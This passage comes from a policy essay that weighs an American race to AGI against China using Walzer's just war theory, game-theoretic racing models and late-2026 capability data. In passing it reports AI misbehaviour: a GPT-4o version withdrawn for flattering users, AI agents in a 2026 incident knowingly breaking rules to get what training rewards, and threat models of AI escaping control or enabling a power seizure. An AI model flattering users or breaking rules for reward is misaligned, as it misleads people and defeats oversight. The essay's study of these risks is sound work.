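The research lead would then produce economic and military power. The first country with AGI could run as many copies as its computers allowed, giving it a vast workforce to design weapons, factories and power plants. Its economy would grow much faster than any other. Its armed forces might learn to find and destroy a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a defense that no missile could get through. A rival whose nuclear weapons no longer deterred attack would have to give in to the leading country's demands.

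The last step in the argument is that the domination would be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, and machines that watch, persuade and police people could end that dependence. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would let a totalitarian government last indefinitely, and Rendall and colleagues call the fear reasonable. If the domination were temporary, a Chinese lead would still be bad, but later generations could recover from it.

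### Why a lead might not be decisive

The political scientist James Fearon disputes that economic strength leads to domination. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Before 1945, he argues, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and economy relative to its enemy's. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population, 7 percent of America's and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either. He compares conflicts between nuclear states to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer one.

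A leader in AI could escape this logic only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or by stopping every one of them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of parts that nobody could rehearse. The defender could build decoys, randomize its movements, and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even with a perfect missile shield, a small nuclear device could be smuggled across a guarded border, as drugs are. A country with a brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories to build it and an army trained to use it.

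He concludes that AI wonder weapons and sudden shifts in world power are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing. He allows for one exception, AI that could control the minds of selected people, and says that people might then have bigger worries than nuclear strategy. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, a danger the United States and China share.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

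The gorilla comparison is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that nuclear deterrence will survive, but it does not answer the specific obstacles Fearon raises. Even a superintelligence would lack the information needed to predict a private coin flip, and factories take time to build. The comparison also does little to support a crash programme, because an unpredictable outcome is a poor basis for calling the programme necessary.

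Fearon makes another argument, which I think is more damaging to the case for racing. If AI could do anything that physics allows, he says, the rational course would be to try to stop all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust any government with that much power, including their own. So the case for racing assumes that AI will be strong enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent but weak enough for Congress to control.

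### What would be lost

American officials usually describe a much smaller loss. In June 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported on a Senate Banking Committee hearing about AI. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not let China "gain a technological edge". Banks said that the leading nation would set the terms of the world's economy and have the military advantage.

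Losing a technological lead does harm. If Chinese companies sold the best AI, American workers and investors would lose income, and foreign hospitals and banks might come to depend on Chinese software. If Chinese forces had the best AI, the American navy might have to stay farther from China's coast. But countries can lose such advantages and still govern themselves. Britain lost its industrial and naval lead to the United States and remained a democracy, although the loss was easier to bear because the United States was friendly.

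Walzer recommends "a wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric", and history supports his advice. In 1793 the British government declared that revolutionary France was a common danger to all the surrounding powers, which gave them a duty to help stop it. In 1917 President Woodrow Wilson told Congress that neutrality was no longer feasible when the peace of the world and the freedom of its peoples were at stake. Looking back, Walzer finds it very strange that anyone thought any outcome of the First World War could pose such a threat. Churchill said much the same about Hitler in 1939, and Walzer thinks he was telling the exact truth. Since leaders use the same words whether or not the threat is real, a government's treatment of the people already in its power is better evidence of the danger it poses.

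By that standard, fear of the Chinese government has some basis. China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in the Xinjiang region, and the UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that its treatment of them may amount to crimes against humanity. A people permanently ruled by such a government would lose something close to what Walzer means by a community's survival. But the government's cruelty to people it already rules does not show that it intends to rule people in other countries, or that it could.

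The danger also depends on the country. Fearon's argument about deterrence applies to countries with nuclear weapons and, less reliably, to their allies. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and no formal defence treaty with the United States, and Fearon accepts that China might use AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on the island. About 23 million people could lose their democracy. That is much closer to Walzer's supreme emergency than the loss of a technological edge, though he might still hesitate to call it one, because he counted even Imperial Japan's conquests as the more ordinary kind of danger. An American official therefore has a better case for pleading emergency on Taiwan's behalf than on behalf of the United States itself. But it is mainly a case for defending Taiwan, and much of what that defence requires, such as submarines and well-hidden missiles,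 does not depend on AGI.

Even if the United States won the AI race with China, Americans could still lose self-government to their own leaders. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson and colleagues on how a head of state or the leader of an AI project might use an AI workforce loyal to one person to seize power.

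### How far behind China was in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

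After the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some observers concluded that the US had lost its AI lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building website interfaces. In a broader ranking, it finished ahead of the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, at 40 percent lower cost. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which reported his argument, put the gap at a couple of weeks.

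Other analysts measure the gap as a percentage difference in test scores. Researchers at Stanford University put it at 2.7 percent in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3 percent in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. Stanford's spring figure is smaller than Bloomberg's June figure, even though Bloomberg's analysts thought China was gaining quickly at the time.

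A small difference in scores can also mean a substantial delay. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 scored 8 points, or roughly 5 percent, below the best closed ones on its index. The open models took about four months to make up that difference.

Kimi K3 did well at building websites, but British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The hacking result is more relevant to a claim about military danger. By the autumn, American companies had also moved ahead again. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists the top scores on Epoch's index as 166, 164 and 162, all for American models. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026)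 put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months and listed export controls among the causes.

How China closes the gap affects whether it can pull ahead. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones, a practice called distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said distillation was not the only explanation for China's progress. A company can catch up with a rival by distilling its model but would struggle to overtake it that way. Greater efficiency is more worrying for Washington, because a laboratory that gets more out of each chip could overtake a richer one if it had as many chips.

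China does not lead in AI for now. American companies have plenty of Nvidia chips, while Chinese companies have fewer. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists the physical limits on both countries, including advanced chip factories, the machines that print circuits on silicon, and electricity. These take years to build, so an advantage in computing power should change more slowly than a ranking of models. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so the advantage will not last forever. They also point out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed a Chinese lead would end American freedom would be unlikely to allow sales that could help China gain that lead.

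American companies have led for more than three years without giving the United States anything like domination over China. Leads of this size have not been decisive so far. A defender can answer that they will become decisive once AI does most AI research, so the date of AGI matters.

### When AGI might arrive

In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved quickly to earlier dates. Rendall and colleagues write that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived.

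Two contributors to the RAND collection show how much the expected date of AGI depends on its definition. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller, a political scientist, does not expect AGI before the 2030s, but his definition requires AI that improves itself without help. He thinks economies and armies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Even if Brundage is right about computer work, Mueller could be right that armies will take longer to change.

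Neither date supports the rivalry argument very well. If the decisive systems arrive in 2027, American companies with a seven-month lead and more chips will probably build them first, and a federal programme that Congress has not yet funded could hardly affect the result. If they arrive in the mid-2030s, China has time to overtake, but Washington has years to watch for signs of it, and Walzer would not call such a danger imminent. The argument is strongest if AGI is near and Fedasiuk is right that the gap is only weeks, because luck, theft or one good idea might then decide who builds it first.

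Defenders can also argue that, although China is behind, a seven-month lead would disappear if American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies did not. That is a good argument against a long one-sided pause of the kind some people feared after Amodei's appeal in September, but it does not show that the government must pay American companies to go faster than they already are.

### What Beijing is trying to do

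Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI and global risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public about AI and gain from policies that favour competition. Their interest in such policies is a reason to distrust the story, though their warnings may still be true.

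Chinese policy documents mostly focus on spreading AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan that set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The government seems at least as interested in getting AI into factories, schools and hospitals as in building one supreme system. Xi's remarks in September about keeping AI under human control fit this reading, although leaders can easily say such things without acting on them.

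Moonshot planned from the start to let anyone download Kimi K3. A state that thought it was close to a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let its best laboratory give it away. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three leading American companies. The Chinese effort therefore looks more like a crowded industry than a centralised weapons programme such as the Manhattan Project.

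There is also evidence on the other side. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News story reporting that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A one-party state can also hide a programme more easily than a democracy can, so a lack of visible signs is weaker evidence that no programme exists than it would be in America. Beijing could also order that the next Kimi model be closed to outsiders.

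China's state spending could serve either aim, using AI in factories or building superintelligence. Its state fund for chips is almost six times the size of its state fund for AI, but both aims would require chips. The AI fund is less than 3 percent of American private investment in AI, which Caixin Global puts at $285.9 billion. Chinese companies and local governments also spend money on AI, so this comparison understates the Chinese effort. Even so, state spending on this scale is hard to describe as a crash programme.

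Mueller raises a possibility that neither reading covers, which is that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and then copying them. It would then stay close behind without trying to get ahead, which would look much like the pattern Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Chinese leaders could change their minds if they came to believe the American talk of a race, and that danger bears on the question of who is causing the emergency.

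### When a state may act before an attack

Governments cannot always wait until a danger is certain, and just war theory does not require them to. Walzer rejects preventive war, fought to stop a rival from growing stronger, but thinks a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat". He requires an obvious intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. He does not count boastful speeches, or ordinary arms racing unless it breaks an agreed limit.

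Walzer's example is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai desert, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, the goal would be to destroy Israel. Egypt could keep its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, but Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not plan to start the war itself. He still considers Israel's first strike legitimate, because Nasser had deliberately put Israel in real danger.

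The AI case meets some of the three conditions better than others, and the evidence of intent is weakest. China aims to lead the world in AI, but Trump has likewise called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, and few Americans regard that as a threat to injure anyone. Beijing's claim to Taiwan comes much closer, but the threat is to Taiwan rather than the whole world.

The evidence of preparation is mixed. Chinese companies are building powerful models, but so are American ones, and the two countries have not agreed on a limit for frontier AI. One neglected benefit of agreeing on a limit is that a breach would give the other side the kind of warning Walzer asks for.

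The condition about waiting is the easiest to meet. If AI research speeds itself up, a country that waited for proof of a Chinese lead might find that it could no longer catch up, which is Brose's point about a lead that is "never recoverable". But this depends on the intelligence explosion, the least certain step in the path to domination. Meeting the condition is also not evidence of what China intends, since any technology that improved fast enough would meet it, even an ally's.

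Funding AI is much less drastic than war, so it should need less proof of danger. In his 2006 preface, Walzer similarly holds that a reasonable perception of danger can justify measures short of war, such as the embargo, inspections and no-fly zones that contained Iraq after 1991. That standard would allow the United States to spend money on watching Chinese laboratories, protecting American models from theft and hardening its military communications. But Walzer is more lenient about such measures because they avoid the unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences of war. A crash programme for AGI might not avoid catastrophe, so it deserves less leniency than a research grant or a spy satellite.

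### Belgium in 1914

Walzer's account of the German invasion of Belgium helps to separate real necessity from the wish for better odds. Belgium was neutral and had done nothing to Germany. On 4 August 1914, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told the German parliament that the invasion broke international law and wronged the Belgians, and he promised to make amends after the war. He said Germany had no choice because France was ready to attack through Belgium and "France could wait, we could not."

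Walzer finds two claims in this speech, that Germany had to invade Belgium to win and that Germany had to win. Neither was true. The General Staff had long favoured the route through Belgium because it promised a quick victory in the west before the Russians were ready in the east. The invasion offered a better chance of winning and fewer German deaths, but Germany had other ways to defend its territory. Defeat would not have threatened Germany's survival either. Walzer thinks the real stakes were Alsace-Lorraine, the African colonies and the like. He says the chancellor's argument had the right structure for a genuine emergency but the wrong content, and that Germany set aside Belgium's rights at the first minute instead of the last.

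Most official American arguments about AI resemble the chancellor's. The United States is ahead, and its leaders want to stay ahead. Ferguson recounts that in May 2026 Trump put off an order asking companies to submit advanced models for voluntary government review. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he did not want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version in June. Trump put off the safety check to protect a lead he already had. He was trying to improve his odds, and Scott and Banks were defending the same kind of advantage.

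Aschenbrenner's case would have both the structure and the content that Walzer asks for if a Chinese lead would bring permanent totalitarian rule, because winning would then be morally necessary in a way that the fight over Alsace-Lorraine never was. His argument depends on an intelligence explosion, the failure of nuclear deterrence, and a Chinese government that wants to use its advantage to impose such rule. On the evidence of late 2026, the explosion is plausible, the failure of deterrence is doubtful, and there is little sign of such intentions outside Taiwan. The danger is serious enough to watch closely and prepare for, but it is not yet the kind that Britain faced in the summer of 1940.

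## How a funded race changes the risk for both sides

American spending on frontier AI may change the danger it is meant to avert. It speeds up a technology that could escape everyone's control, and Beijing can see the spending and respond to it. Officials who defend the race usually treat the danger from China as fixed and ask only whether American money is enough to avert it.

### How speed adds to the danger

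When a company builds a more capable model, its researchers need time to find out how the model misbehaves and fix it before a better one arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of models is current for half as long. Researchers then have half the time to study it or use it as an assistant, so they will have done less safety work by the time they reach any given level of capability. A race could in principle bring in enough extra safety researchers to make up for this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to pull people and computing power towards building better models.

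The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the most capable system a developer has built with the most capable system it could build safely. Development becomes unsafe when the first exceeds the second. Much safety research consists of tests that show when this is about to happen, but these tests are nearly useless to a developer that will not stop.

Good tests and obedient AI would still leave other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, and only one depends on misaligned AI. In the others, whoever controls an obedient AGI uses it to seize power, a rival starts a war to prevent that, a series of smaller shocks weakens societies until they collapse, or people gradually hand over decisions to AI because competitors who do so are winning. Governments would need laws, agreements and institutions to address these dangers, and those take years to build.

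Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that starts a race may lose it, set off a war, or help humanity lose control of the technology. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries about a "flash war", in which each side's automated systems would respond to the other's moves faster than any human could step in. The name refers to the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

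### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) gave the first mathematical model of the temptation to trade safety for speed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

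A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The model also includes a number for how widely ability varies, which determines how much ability counts compared with taking risks. Suppose this number is 1, so that a team with no ability and no precautions can tie with the most able team taking every precaution. If two teams with full enmity know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams under the same conditions, it is 80 percent. With two teams and half as much enmity, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

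In the model, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. Consider the case of two teams where ability counts for twice as much as skimping on safety, and each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any abilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

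Public money can change several of these numbers, and not all in the same direction. Describing AI as a fight for survival raises enmity, but merging a country's companies into one project, as Aschenbrenner expected Washington to do, reduces the number of teams, which usually lowers the risk. In the first version of the model, five companies at half enmity face a 60 percent chance of disaster, while two national projects at full enmity face 50 percent. This result is more favorable to a Manhattan Project than its critics tend to allow. The congressional commission's proposal may not achieve it, because it offered contracts to several companies without asking them to merge.

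The size of the leader's advantage matters when the teams know each other's ability. The runner-up could still win by dropping enough of its precautions, so the leader takes just enough risk to make that not worthwhile. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would double the safety level. A crash programme that Congress sells as a fight against a "supervillain" might widen the lead but also increase the enmity.

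These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that no team can call off the race and that a disaster is no worse for a team than missing the prize. The second assumption is odd when the disaster is human extinction. Later models change both assumptions.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who call the race inevitable are usually thinking of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that game and change its payoffs in three steps. The payoff numbers represent only how a country ranks the outcomes.

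| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

After the first two changes, a cautious government would still race. At the third stage, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. A sceptic who expects any agreement with Beijing to fail will not accept that increase.

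Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the extra danger only when both countries race, but a country racing alone could also lose control of what it builds. Counting that danger too is a simple repair. If it lowers the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint without any assumption about treaties.

The game is then a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to do whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also arrive at a trust dilemma, but with more lopsided payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, the threshold is one in three.

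In a trust dilemma, public money matters as evidence of what a country will do. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Washington will hold back. Beijing should then hold back too, given Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs. If Congress funds the programme that the commission proposed and Beijing's estimate falls to 20 percent, Beijing should race, and Congress would have caused the race that it cited as its reason for spending.

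Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they don't think any rival is. Under their payoffs, racing would then be the better choice. A defender of the spending could therefore accept almost all of their analysis and still support the spending, given good evidence that China will race regardless. The evidence from late 2026 more strongly suggests that China is following closely and could be provoked.

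### Why the race may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman base their payoffs on a longer argument, which accepts the two main assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The case for racing needs both, because a country could safely come second if superintelligence were not decisive, and nobody would be racing if governments did not understand its importance. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous in three ways.

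The first risk is war. If an American programme would leave China and Russia defenceless, both have reason to sabotage or attack it before it succeeds. Washington could avoid this in only a few ways, and each weakens the case for racing. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing to build it. Washington might hide its progress, but data centres, power use and chip supplies are hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that it leaves no time for precautions. Weak security would let spies steal the American models and erase the lead, while strong security would make an attack more tempting.

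The second risk is loss of control. An AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones if nobody controlled it. If AI is powerful enough to make a Chinese victory so frightening, an accident is equally frightening. Katzke and Futerman think an accident is also more likely if AI can give one side a decisive advantage. Rivals would keep up if AI improved gradually, so the advantage has to come from a very sudden leap, which would leave little time to adapt methods of control that worked on weaker systems.

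The third danger is dictatorship at home, which Rendall and colleagues also raise. A system that can overpower every foreign army gives whoever controls it the same advantage over the rest of the country, and a racing programme would create that power quickly, in secret and without public debate.

The argument about severity is very persuasive. The argument about likelihood is weaker, because AI systems might help researchers control their successors, and a sudden leap in AI could speed up that work. The argument about war is the most disputed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would attack a nuclear power over a technology that many of them regard as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think leaders might take similar risks if they could see a rival's AI improving itself, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan,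 which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which trailing countries regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

A defender of a crash programme can avoid this argument by denying, as Fearon does, that superintelligence would be decisive, but that would also remove most of the emergency case for the programme.

A better reply is that a dangerous race may still be safer than losing. Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which Washington regards as equally bad. Washington should then go ahead, because the risk of disaster is 10 percent if it builds superintelligence and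 20 percent if it doesn't.

The example states the rivalry argument fairly and shows what can overturn it. Washington should not go ahead if haste raises the chance of losing control from 10 to 25 percent, if the programme adds an 11 percent chance of a ruinous war, or if American restraint would lower the chance of a Chinese programme from 20 to 5 percent. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and officials who invoke necessity have not published their guesses.

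### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a self-interested country should stop racing. They assign a payoff of 1 to a safe victory and, if the winner takes everything, 0 to a safe defeat. A catastrophe gives both countries a negative payoff. Each country either pauses or races. Racing improves its chance of winning, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its AI causes a catastrophe. The table uses their formulas to show one country's average payoff when both are equally capable and fairly sure superintelligence is possible.

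| | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 5 | Catastrophe costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| Best policy | Race whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Pause whatever the rival does |

The left-hand column is the prisoner's dilemma. When the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6, the game becomes the trust dilemma in the middle column. At about 8.9 it moves to the right-hand column, where a country should stop even while its rival continues. So two people can agree on every fact about China and the 15 percent and still disagree about racing, because one thinks extinction is twice as bad as defeat and the other thinks it is incomparably worse.

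The second threshold is high because one country's pause reduces the risk only slightly. When only one of two equal countries races, the racer wins about 82 percent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 percent. This is the best argument against stopping alone, and it doesn't depend on hostility to China.

These thresholds change when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win an even contest 73 percent of the time. It should pause once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 4.3 on the model's scale, even if the rival races. The follower should keep racing against a racing leader until the harm reaches about 13.4, because it will probably lose unless it takes risks. If the leader does pause, the follower should join it at any harm above about 2.8. So between 4.3 and 8.9, both countries should stop if one has a clear lead, whereas two equal countries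 might race out of mistrust. The United States is ahead, so on this model it has weaker reasons to race than China does.

A smaller prize also favours restraint. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the benefits, the thresholds for two equal countries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Anyone who accepts Fearon's argument that the loser's nuclear weapons would still protect it should therefore find a pause easier to justify.

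The model leaves out a lot, including repeated choices and the option to fund both speed and safety. Its inputs are judgements. The 15 percent, for example, is based loosely on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

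Governments' choices depend on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising, and cite the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. The order is dated evidence of Washington's view, since Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hegseth's memo, in which he ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, belongs in the left-hand column. The public may be further to the right. In a poll by the institute, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

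### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner replies that a country with "a healthy lead" can "cash in" part of it and spend the extra months on alignment. Both models partly support him. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead means more precautions, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, it makes a pause rational at a lower cost.

This justifies public spending only if the money widens the lead, and it may not. China could spend more in response, or steal the results. Brundage cites RAND researchers who think the leading companies are years away from protecting their models against the most capable state hackers.

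The leader also has to be willing to use up some of its lead. So far the American government has tried to protect its lead, as when Trump put off the voluntary review of new models. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and could then make Beijing accept its safety rules. They see little sign that the current administration would want such rules. A different president might, so the argument supports a certain kind of government more than it supports state spending.

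Defenders of speed also say that safety research needs capable models, because methods tested on weak systems may not work on strong ones, and strong systems could do much of the research themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, but disbanded the team working on it in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help, but argue that a race shortens the time researchers have with each one, and that no amount of alignment research will persuade Beijing and Washington to trust each other. The need for capable models is a good reason to build them at some point, but it does not show that anyone needs to build them before a rival does.

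In a collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says she thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments can only guess what their rivals have. Between 1945 and 1962, American and Soviet leaders knew little about each other's intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI came quickly and in the open, governments would have less time to misjudge each other, and they could use the systems to predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

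Kreps is talking about war, and Armstrong and colleagues about accidents, so both can be right. Knowing exactly how close a rival is might prevent a panicked attack but also encourage both sides to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to see each other's test results and the size of each other's training runs, and she concedes that a country betting on a temporary edge may prefer to hide them. A secret, Manhattan-style programme would bring the speed she wants without that openness. She also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would make the murky period before it long and leave plenty of time for safety research.

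### What competition has done to safeguards

Brundage found in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said that the company might relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. He accepts that better testing procedures explain some of the change, but if they explained all of it, companies would be catching more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had just had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much.

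Anthropic has warned about the danger of AI more loudly than most of its rivals, but in February 2026 it dropped its earlier commitments to pause development unilaterally. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the decision in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than a thousand people signed the statement.

Some safeguards have improved. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it could protect its most capable models against sophisticated criminals, though not against states. A company's safeguards can improve every year and still become less adequate if its models become dangerous faster.

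In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research (METR 2026). METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey that METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk, and it overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it.

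In November METR published its own assessment, based on internal data from Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had used this doubling as a hypothetical example. It means that Anthropic's researchers have less time with each generation of models than they used to, though it does not show that the company cut its safety work in half. Anthropic also withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

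The competitors in these cases are mostly American companies, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry with China. It also doesn't prove that competition has made any model dangerous. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a 2026 hacking incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get what their training rewards. The incident is evidence of a control problem, but OpenAI might have had the same problem without competitors.

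### How much of the race public money drives

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite low government spending on cutting-edge AI as one reason to doubt that a true race to AGI has begun. Even at their maximum value, the Pentagon's contracts with four leading AI companies come to less than a third of one percent of a year's private investment in American AI. If Congress cancelled them, the companies would go on competing for customers, engineers and investors. Today's public money therefore adds little to the danger and probably just as little to the American lead.

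A defender of the spending can't easily argue that it would win the race without making the race more dangerous. Both effects come from speeding up American companies, so a programme too small to increase the danger is also too small to win. A programme large enough to keep China behind would add to the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe.

The government can also affect the race without spending much, for instance by granting a DX rating or faster permits. It is the only body in the country that could make all the American companies slow down at once, which would solve the part of the problem that comes from their competition with each other. A government that has promised the public it will win the race is less likely to do that.

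The effect of a large public programme can depend on its design. A programme that merged the leading laboratories, protected their work from theft and had to stop when tests went badly would remove some of the domestic competition that Brundage describes, although the Chinese government might still find it alarming.

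## Proportionality: weighing the danger averted against the danger created

A public programme big enough to keep China behind would probably also make a catastrophe more likely, so its defenders have to show that the harm it averts outweighs the added risk. Walzer keeps one such limit even in a supreme emergency, that the remedy must not cause a worse disaster. His only example of something worse than the loss of a community is the destruction of humanity.

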